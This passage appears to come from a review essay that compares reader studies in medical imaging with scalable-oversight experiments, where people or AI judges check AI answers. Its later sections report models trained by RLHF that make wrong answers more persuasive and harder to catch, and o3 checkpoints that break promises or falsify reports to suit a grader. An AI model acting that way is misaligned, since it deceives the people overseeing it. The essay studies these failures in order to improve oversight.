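Alignment researchers also use stand-ins for people. An AI judge may accept or reject answers in place of a human overseer, and a language model may play a patient or customer who asks a chatbot for help. Later sections cover experiments with both. Research on model observers in imaging doesn't cover these stand-ins, but it suggests several checks for them.

A researcher should decide whether the judge represents the best available observer or a particular kind of person. If a powerful model finds the mistake in an answer, the answer contains enough evidence for an observer with that model's knowledge to find it. An engineer with fifteen minutes might still miss it. To predict the engineer's decisions, the researcher would need a judge whose hit and false alarm rates match those of engineers on the same answers. Getting that match might require using a weaker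 model or limiting what the model sees.

Matching those rates on average isn't enough if the purpose is to compare two forms of help. Suppose a company uses a judge to test whether written critiques improve its staff's decisions. A judge that finds most mistakes unaided may gain nothing from the critiques, as the model observer gained little from U-Net, and the company would wrongly drop critiques its staff needed. The validation should therefore measure people and the judge with and without critiques, and compare how much each improves.

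The variety of simulated users also needs checking. If they all describe their problem clearly and follow advice carefully, a test with them will miss failures that occur when people leave out a symptom or misread the answer. Comparing average success rates might not reveal this, so researchers should also compare how widely the results vary and which mistakes occur.

Validation may also become outdated sooner for an AI judge than for a model observer in imaging. None of the denoisers in these studies learned from the observer's decisions, but an AI system trained on a judge's verdicts can adapt to that judge. The judge could then disagree with people about the system's answers after training, even if it agreed with them about the earlier answers, so the developer would have to repeat the comparison with people.

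## Radiologists in reader studies and in screening

In a reader study, radiologists make a stated decision about each image, such as whether it shows a tumour, and researchers score the decisions against ground truth. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, distinguish this from a survey of which features doctors like. The FDA, where they work, generally wants a reader study when a doctor has to interpret an AI tool's output.

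### Many readers and many cases

The usual design is the multi-reader, multi-case study. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes its most common form, in which every reader rates every case twice, once with each of the two methods being compared. Because the same radiologists read the same patients' scans with both methods, a difference can't arise from one method having better doctors or easier scans. A split-plot design reduces each reader's work by giving groups of readers different sets of cases.

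Readers might remember a scan they have already seen, so researchers shuffle the order of cases and methods and often leave at least a month between two readings of the same case, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. Readers also don't know which patients are ill or how common the disease is in the set.

Researchers may use biopsies, later scans, a different kind of scan or a panel of experts to establish ground truth for patients. *G4 & the balanced metric family* describes panels whose members stay separate from the readers, since otherwise the readers would partly be judged against their own opinions. A panel is still weaker evidence than a biopsy, because experts looking at the same image can miss the same lesion.

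The analysis has to allow for chance in the choice of both readers and cases. Suppose five radiologists read the same scans with and without an AI tool, and their AUCs change by +0.10, +0.04, +0.02, 0 and −0.01. The average gain is 0.03, but one reader accounts for two thirds of it. Based only on the spread among readers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.08, so another five radiologists might gain nothing. Adding more cases would make the estimates for these five readers more precise but wouldn't reveal much about other radiologists.

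Adding readers doesn't make up for a shortage of cases either. If ten radiologists each look at 20 lesions, the study has 200 readings but only 20 lesions, and if four of those happen to be unusually faint, all ten readers will do badly on the same four. A standard model separates these influences:

θ̂_ij = μ + τ_i + R_j + (τR)_ij + ε_ij

Here θ̂_ij is the AUC of reader j with method i, μ is the overall average, τ_i is the effect of the method, R_j is the reader's general skill, and (τR)_ij is how much that reader in particular gains or loses with that method. The errors ε_ij are correlated because all the readers read the same cases.

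### Liver scans that looked better and showed fewer lesions

Jensen, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases*, scanned 51 people with colorectal cancer twice in one breath-hold, once at the standard X-ray dose and once at about a third of it. They reconstructed the standard scans with filtered back projection, a conventional method, and the low-dose scans with a neural network. Three radiologists looked for liver lesions and rated image quality out of five. The table combines the published abstract with further figures from Delfino and colleagues.

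| | Standard dose, conventional | Reduced dose, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean quality rating (out of 5) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Contrast-to-noise ratio of metastases | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Lesions found (of 161) | 159 | 136 |
| Lesions of 5 mm or less found (of 65) | 63 | 47 |
| Lesions characterised correctly (of 161) | 129 | 108 |

Both the opinion score and the automatic score were better for the images in which radiologists found fewer lesions. Most of the loss was in lesions of 5 mm or less. The researchers concluded that detection of larger lesions was preserved, but the figures imply that readers found all 96 of them at the standard dose and 89 at the reduced dose, so there may have been a small loss there too. The radiologists rated the low-dose images higher but reported less confidence about individual lesions in them. Their confidence about individual lesions was a better indication of their performance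 than their ratings of whole images.

Because the dose and the reconstruction method changed together, this study can't show which caused the loss. Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately in *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*. They scanned 44 people with known liver metastases at three doses and reconstructed every scan both with AI and with iterative reconstruction, an older method of reducing noise. Two radiologists read the images without knowing the dose or the method. A lesion counted as found if either radiologist marked it with at least intermediate confidence.

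| Dose and reconstruction | Contrast-to-noise ratio | Lesions found (of 348) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, iterative | 5.6 | 289 (83%) |
| Standard, AI | 9.1 | 289 (83%) |
| Medium (54%), iterative | 4.2 | 222 (64%) |
| Medium (54%), AI | 7.0 | 227 (65%) |
| Low (36%), iterative | 3.6 | 201 (58%) |
| Low (36%), AI | 6.3 | 205 (59%) |

AI reconstruction reduced noise by 40% on average but made no significant difference to detection at any dose. Lowering the dose significantly reduced detection, from 83% to 59%. The lower-dose scans were at a small disadvantage because they were taken slightly later, when the contrast agent in the liver had begun to fade, and because the radiologist who set the ground truth used the standard-dose scans along with each patient's earlier and later imaging. Neither disadvantage seems large enough to explain the fall.

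The missed lesions in the 2022 study were therefore probably due mainly to the lower dose, while the AI made the images look unharmed by it. An earlier study without AI supports this. *Detection of Colorectal Hepatic Metastases Is Superior at Standard Radiation Dose CT* (Jensen, Wagner-Bartak and colleagues, 2019) found that even a modest dose reduction impaired detection and that iterative reconstruction didn't restore it. AI reconstruction may still help in some settings. *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection* compared one conventional and three AI reconstructions of the same scans at a single hospital and reported better detection with AI.

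### How far to shorten an MRI scan

In *Task-based assessment for neural networks*, Herman, Roca and colleagues (2024) compared two similarity scores with human observers as ways to decide how much less data a hospital could collect to speed up a scan. They trained a U-Net to reconstruct images from half, a third, a quarter or a fifth of the usual data. Four people then viewed pairs of images and chose the one that contained a small blurred disc.

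A hospital that relied on either score, SSIM or a normalised version of RMSE, would have collected a third of the data, the last setting before a steep loss of quality. That is one step below the half that the observers' performance supported, and so too little data for this task. An earlier version of the paper, *Task-Based Assessment for Neural Networks* (2022), explains that the average scores changed little between a half and a third, then dropped more sharply at a quarter.

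The researchers deliberately made the disc barely detectable, so a third of the data may still be enough for some diagnoses. The observers also didn't have to search the image.

### Choosing among too many tasks

Delfino and colleagues divide assessments of image quality into task-based tests, ratings by readers, and scores computed from the image. The three methods give different results because only task-based tests measure whether the image contains what the doctor needs. Computed similarity scores change little when a small lesion is lost, and a reader rating the image overall may not notice the loss either.

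They think AI makes the disagreement more dangerous, and illustrate this with a brain scan to which they added a simulated lesion. With a quarter of the data, the lesion was visible in both a conventional and an AI reconstruction. With an eighth, it vanished from both. The conventional image looked so poor that a radiologist would probably have distrusted it, but the AI image looked good enough for a diagnosis. Its RMSE was lower than that of the conventional image made with a quarter of the data, in which the lesion was visible. AI can also add false findings. Delfino and colleagues cite the case of a 30-year-old man whose hip MRI, reconstructed by neural networks, showed cartilage damage he didn't have.

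The FDA doesn't require a reader study for every diagnosis a scanner might support. Most imaging devices enter the US market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Many are approved for a very general use, such as producing cross-sectional images of the whole body, which manufacturers support with laboratory tests, overall quality assessments and sample images. Delfino and colleagues, writing in a personal capacity and not for the agency, explain that the law favours the least burdensome evidence that is adequate, and that the agency wants to treat similar products consistently. The agency also accepts that quantitative measures can sometimes replace clinical tests. A manufacturer who wants to claim that a device is safe and effective for a specific task has to supply data on that task.

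Critics of task-based evaluation can cite this as proof that it is impractical for anything with many uses, such as a scanner or a chatbot. One reply is to test a few representative tasks, and the liver studies suggest including hard ones. In the study by Njølstad and colleagues, detection of lesions over 10 mm fell only from 90% with a standard iterative scan to 87% with a low-dose AI scan, while detection of smaller lesions fell from 79% to 45%. A test with only large lesions would have missed nearly all of the harm. Passing a test with small, faint lesions gives some assurance about large ones, which are less affected by noise and blurring, but none about invented cartilage damage. The evaluator therefore also needs a task for each other known kind of failure. Delfino and colleagues caution that it is usually unknown whether performance on one task carries over to another.

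The other reply, which they favour, is to develop cheap scores and validate them as surrogates for performance on clinical tasks. In the liver data, the contrast-to-noise ratio ranks the three doses of iterative reconstruction in the same order as lesion detection does, so a researcher who validated it on those images alone would have trusted it. But it ranks the low-dose AI images (6.3) above the standard iterative ones (5.6), even though the radiologists found 84 more lesions in the latter. Researchers therefore need to check a surrogate against readers again whenever they evaluate a new kind of processing. For the same reason, an automatic score validated on one language model's answers may fail on the next model's.

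People should check a score against at least one task before relying on it, however many tasks are possible. Developers can also limit their claims to the tasks they have tested, which the FDA's distinction between general and specific uses encourages.

### Six levels of efficacy

Most reader studies reach only the second of the six levels of evidence that Fryback and Thornbury published in 1991. The table applies all six to a mammography tool:

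| Level | What an evaluator could measure |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical efficacy | Sharpness and noise of the image |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Detection rate, false alarm rate, AUC |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | How often the tool changes the radiologist's estimate of the chance of cancer |
| 4. Therapeutic efficacy | How often it changes the treatment a woman receives |
| 5. Patient outcome | Deaths from breast cancer, and harm from unnecessary treatment |
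| 6. Societal efficacy | Cost for each year of healthy life gained |

Fryback and Thornbury argued that success at a lower level is necessary for success at a higher one but doesn't guarantee it. Accuracy can also differ between a laboratory and a clinic, so a tool may fail in the clinic before anyone considers its effect on treatment.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) programs mark suspicious places on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, the FDA first approved CAD for mammography in 1998, the public insurer Medicare was paying for it by 2002, and radiologists used it for 74% of US mammograms in 2008.

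Early results were encouraging. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a study by Freer and Ulissey in which CAD raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49 and the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7%. The radiologists read each mammogram on their own first and then looked at the program's marks. The second look could add cancers to the total but could hardly remove any, so the study couldn't show whether radiologists would look less carefully if they expected the program's help.

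A laboratory test gave more ambiguous results. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom had a cancer that was found after an apparently normal screening. With CAD, the detection rate rose from 32% to 42%, and the false alarm rate rose from 17% to 24%. Under the equal-variance model, d′ was 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it, so nearly all the extra detections are what we would expect if the radiologists had simply recalled more women.

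The results were worse in clinical use. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) studied US clinics between 1998 and 2002 and found that accuracy was lower with CAD (AUC 0.87) than without it (0.92). According to the review, a 2011 follow-up found more recalls with CAD but no improvement in sensitivity or in the stage or size of the invasive tumours found.

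These were observational studies, and the clinics that bought CAD may have differed from the others or still been learning to use it. Inexperience became a less plausible explanation when Lehman and colleagues (2015) examined later digital mammograms in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. However, *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* cites a systematic review in which most studies found that CAD helped a single radiologist find more cancers, though with more recalls.

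The many false marks may partly explain the disappointing results. CAD made an average of 2.8 marks per woman in the laboratory test. At that rate, screening 1,000 women would produce 2,800 marks for perhaps half a dozen cancers. In one study that *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites, radiologists dismissed 97.4% of the marks, and people used to dismissing nearly every mark could easily dismiss a correct one.

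### Why accurate predictions may not help radiologists

A more accurate program doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each disease. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

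Most of the radiologists read different patients under each condition. A group of 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. Another 35 read 50 patients first without AI and then with it. Five chest specialists supplied the standard for each of the 324 patients in the pool, so "accuracy" here means agreement with experts. The main results also held with other ways of setting the standard.

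CheXpert's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' judgments gave an AUC of 0.88, so the two together contained more information than either alone. But seeing the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced the average distance between their probabilities and the expert standard by 4%.

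The radiologists took the AI into account, moving their probabilities 18% closer to its predictions. They did better with the AI's help when it confidently predicted that a disease was absent or when they were unsure themselves. They did worse when the AI's prediction was uncertain or when they had been confident, without it, that the disease was absent. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

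An ideal observer can't do worse with more information, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for errors in how the radiologists combined the two sources. Their model is

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds from own information)

When someone correctly combines the AI's prediction with their own information, b and d are both 1, and the likelihood ratio includes only what the prediction adds to what they already know. In the best-fitting model, b was below d, meaning that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its predictions as independent of their own reading, although both were based partly on the same X-ray.

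Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow that raises the odds of disease from even to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The AI responds to the same shadow and its output adds no new evidence, so the probability should stay at 75%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice reaches odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. Giving the AI's output half the weight it would deserve as independent evidence lowers this to 84%, which is still too high. But when the output does contain independent evidence, half weight makes too little use of it.

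Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own information properly. Evaluators therefore have to test the combination of an AI system and its users, because measuring the accuracy of each separately doesn't show how well they will perform together.

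### The MASAI trial

In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial, AI was used to determine whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and to help them find suspicious areas. The control group had standard double reading, by two radiologists without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to the two groups.

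| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled round. Counting these is a better test than counting the cancers found at screening, because some of those might never have caused harm. The trial met its goal of showing that the interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher with AI than without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as an established reduction, which the data don't support.

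The improvement in sensitivity is clearer, but it doesn't show how many women benefited. Based on the rates, screening found about 80 more cancers with AI than without it (about 340 versus 260), but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them sooner may have helped. Others might never have caused symptoms. Later screening rounds could help to distinguish these cases, but the trial hasn't shown an effect on deaths.

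MASAI is still much stronger evidence than any laboratory study of the same system would be, because radiologists used the system in a working screening programme and the main result didn't depend on their opinion of it. The trial may have succeeded partly because the AI helped allocate work, which is closer to what Agarwal and colleagues recommend than simply showing radiologists a probability. The trial can't confirm this, because it didn't test the allocation and the detection help separately.

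Another Swedish trial used AI to decide which women should get an MRI after a normal mammogram. MRI finds more tumours than mammography, but hospitals can't offer it to everyone (Gudmundsson, 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*). Among the women the AI identified as high risk, the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower in those who had an MRI (Hall, 2026, *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*). This shows that the extra scan helped the women the AI selected. A trial would have to compare AI with an existing selection method, such as breast density, to show that AI selects better.

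England launched a larger trial in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it involves nearly 700,000 women over three years.

### From laboratory readings to patients

Petrick and colleagues acknowledge that reader studies differ from clinical work. The readers often see only the image, without the patient's history or earlier scans, and researchers include a far higher proportion of sick patients than a clinic would see. The higher proportion makes it easier to detect a difference between two methods, but the absolute rates may not carry over to the clinic. In the CAD laboratory test, where a quarter of the women had cancer, unaided radiologists recalled 17% of those without it. In MASAI's control group, where well under 1% had cancer, the figure was 1.5%. The mammograms and the radiologists also differed, but the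 gap is too large for a laboratory false alarm rate to be a sound basis for planning a screening service.

Comparisons between methods are more likely to carry over to clinical practice, though this depends on the reason for the difference. In the low-dose liver scans, experienced radiologists with no time limit missed small lesions that they could find at the standard dose. Busier radiologists are unlikely to do better, although earlier scans might show them where to look. A gain from an AI tool is harder to extrapolate, because it depends on how people use the tool. Radiologists may check every mark the tool makes when they know researchers are scoring them, but stop doing so after months of false alarms in the clinic. The CAD laboratory test predicted the extra recalls that researchers later found in US clinics, but not the lack of a clear gain in sensitivity.

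Even a reliable difference in detection may not affect treatment. The people in both liver studies had known metastases. Finding one more small tumour could change which part of the liver a surgeon removes, but it might change nothing for someone already receiving chemotherapy for several tumours. Some of the lesions that radiologists missed were also probably benign.

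## Experiments with people and AI judges overseeing AI answers

In an oversight experiment, a judge decides whether an AI system's answer is right, and an experimenter who knows the truth counts the correct decisions. The design resembles a reader study, with answers in place of scans. The experimenter picks questions on which the judge lacks something, such as expertise, time or a document containing the answer. Researchers use these experiments to learn how people or weaker AI systems could check the work of systems that know more than they do, a problem called scalable oversight.

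The design comes from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, known as sandwiching. Researchers find a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts, let ordinary people work with the model, and score their answers against the experts'. In an early test, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues found that people who answered difficult questions while talking to a language model did better than either people or the model alone.

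In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for part of this gain. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the others, for an accuracy of 65%, while the model is right 75% of the time. Copying the model instead of guessing raises the person's accuracy to 82.5%, which is higher than either would score alone, although the person has never caught the model in a mistake. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same strategy gives 96.5%, so the person adds almost nothing. Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare oversight methods with simply deferring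 to the model.

### Answers trained to pass a human check

Many developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of answers, train a reward model to predict the ratings, and then adjust the chatbot to raise the reward model's scores. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this training makes answers more correct or only more convincing.

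In their first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for the problem (34 on average). Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one trained to imitate people's verdicts on similar arguments and one trained on preference votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward correlated more strongly with people's verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness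 did (0.49), and almost as strongly as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers in the first task. They had three minutes per question and could consult the story. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. The judges earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

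| | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from preference votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Judges approved more answers after training, but the answers were barely more correct. In the first row, the judges ended up less accurate than random guessing.

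Wen and colleagues call the last column the false positive rate. If the judge's task is to detect wrong answers, as in the earlier example of a company's overseer, these false positives are misses, and the detection rate for wrong programs fell from about 70% to 52%. The researchers calculated the false positive rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain its rise.

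The programming judges' approval rate rose by 14.3 points and their error rate by 14.4, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. Leniency alone doesn't explain this, because more lenient judges would also have accepted more of the correct programs, offsetting some of their new mistakes. The judges weren't less careful either, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

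The wrong answers had become harder to recognise after training. Arguments for them were more consistent, and their invented or selectively quoted evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs written before training typically failed the first test a judge tried, while those written afterwards were harder to read, and some passed all of the judge's three to five tests. A classifier that reads a model's internal activity could almost perfectly detect bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the wrong programs written after training.

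### How optimising for a judge changes the errors

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly. Of its 60 wrong answers, 42 contain an obvious mistake and 18 a subtle one, and the judge rejects only the obvious mistakes. The judge therefore approves 58 answers, gives 82 correct verdicts, and detects 70% of the wrong answers.

The developer then trains the model to win approval. If it can't learn to answer the other 60 questions correctly, it can still gain reward by making its mistakes less obvious. After 24 of the obvious mistakes become subtle, the judge approves 82 answers, but it gives only 58 correct verdicts and detects 30% of the wrong answers.

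| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40 | 40 |
| Answers approved | 58 | 82 |
| Correct verdicts | 82 | 58 |

The judge applies the same standard throughout, but its detection rate falls because the mix of errors has changed. A radiologist's detection rate would fall in the same way if a clinic began to see mostly early tumours. A developer who measured the judge's accuracy before training would therefore overestimate it afterwards, and one who tracked only approval would think the model had improved.

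The harm arises because the reward does not always match correctness. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the answers became more correct, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. A reward based on a judge's decisions is safe only to the extent that the judge decides correctly, including on the kinds of answer that training will produce.

### Whether ordinary training has this effect

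In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training exaggerated these results. By their estimate, the training software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward model received no story. Since neither the model being trained nor the reward model had the information to tell right answers from wrong ones, training could do little to make the answers more accurate, but it could make them more persuasive.

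Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used preference votes, this time with full stories, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model and the smaller changes but cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't test the remaining changes separately, so that difference may be due to the newer model or to one of the smaller changes, such as having the model reason step by step.

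Wen and colleagues reply to the critique in a version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They point out that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to represent a reviewer with no time to check a long document. That is a fair reason to withhold it from the reward model, but not from the model that has to answer the question.

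The programming result is less vulnerable to this criticism. Length limits cut off about a third of the problems, and a limit on the length of programs may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. But the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect, and they didn't repeat the human part of either experiment. People accepted more of these wrong answers after training, but it is much less certain how often a well-run training process produces such answers. A reward for passing two simple tests is also only a rough imitation of RLHF.

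### Models that follow the grader

Training can make answers more pleasing to a judge even if the model contains no information about the judge. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the more specific possibility that a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

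The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The preferences need to conflict because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that the developers wanted the same thing.

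In the main test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. This is how often it broke the promise, in about 300 runs per condition:

| | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

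The effect of the documents grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also ran 14 coding tests with documents about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, later versions more strongly favored the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers, though on some tests the increase was small or uncertain.

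Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three other models, each trained to please a known party. It correctly identified the models trained to favour the grader and the developer, but in three of four tests it found that the model trained to favour users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers blame weak training of that model, but the result leaves some doubt about how well the method measures absolute preferences. The growth during o3's training is stronger evidence because it comes from comparing versions of the same model. It still doesn't show how the released o3 would behave, because these versions had no safety training.

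The late version kept its promise in 91% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An evaluator who saw only those runs might conclude that the model was fairly honest. To find out whether it would stay honest under a different grader, the evaluator has to vary what the model has learned about the grader, or at least test it without any sign that someone is scoring honesty.

### Giving people a second argument

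If convincing answers mislead people, hearing the opposite case might help. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. They hoped lies would be harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, first alone and then after three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, during which they could ask questions. The researchers drew on 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, and gave GPT-4o relevant sources to cite.

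Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. People with mainstream views were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the advantage was about 5 points and not statistically significant.

Consultancy did badly partly because the researchers assigned the consultant its side at random, so it defended the wrong answer about half the time. Going by their breakdown of the sessions, people gave the right verdict 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth, but only 37% when it defended a falsehood. A consultant that chose its own side would probably be right more often. If people responded to it in the same way, consultancy would match debate when the consultant was right about 70% of the time, and do better than debate above that. Random assignment is a reasonable way to test how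 well people resist an untrustworthy system, but a weaker test of whether debate would help them use a system that is usually right.

Recchia and colleagues studied the latter situation in two new experiments. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. All could question a chatbot, and half first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

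After the conversation, people who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and those who hadn't were right 69% of the time. Accuracy didn't improve significantly more with the arguments than without them, and neither group beat the 75% they could have achieved by always accepting the model's answer. An exploratory analysis found that the arguments helped when the model was wrong. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a test of overall accuracy could easily miss this benefit.

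In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then researched it online for up to about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. The spread of individual scores suggests that the list's true effect on these 48 questions lies roughly between 3 percentage points worse and 1 better.

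For every wrong answer, experts had judged at least one item on the list likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction. But people in both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. This is the confirmation bias in the paper's title, a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They assigned 507 people to five conditions, including a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and a consultancy with a single copy. Each participant judged one case about a little-known scientific or technical development, and roughly half the participants in each condition started with a false general belief about their topic.

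Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant increase, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. But the debate group started well below chance, so it had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups of that size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in final accuracy between the two would be about −6 to +24 points. The study is therefore stronger evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs than that it outperforms consultancy.

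A reviewer who is right 58% of the time is also not much use. Carro and colleagues found two ways to improve accuracy. When they pooled individual judgments from two of the conditions and kept only those made with at least 85% confidence, 75% were right, but only 28% of the cases remained. When they combined several people's verdicts by vote, the result was right 62.5% of the time after the debate, up from 43.1% before it. Letting the people discuss the case after the debate made no further difference.

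### AI judges and training labels

Training an AI with debate would require verdicts on far more answers than people could read, so the judge would usually be another AI system standing in for a person, as a model observer does in imaging. Carro and colleagues had several language models that were weaker than the debaters judge the debates. The table shows the models that they gave no instructions about what to believe.

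| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The paper's title draws too sharp a contrast. GPT-5.2 improved, and so did Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o in another test, where the researchers instructed the judges to hold either a true or a false general belief. Most of the AI judges also started at 85% accuracy or higher, so they had far fewer mistakes to correct than people did. Even so, the method reduced one judge's accuracy by 25 points and raised another's by 5, so it isn't safe to use without testing it on the particular judge. In the COVID-19 study, by contrast, language models that imitated people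 with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest why some AI judges benefit from debate. They studied a simpler kind of debate, in which one model proposes and defends an answer and a critic says whether it agrees. A weaker model then labels the answer right or wrong, as it would in training. They compared this with a consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. Neither model had to defend an answer it had judged to be wrong.

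They tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, three on 976 programming problems and two on 120 visual puzzles. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right answers and for wrong answers, which gives a low score to a judge that accepts everything. Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two.

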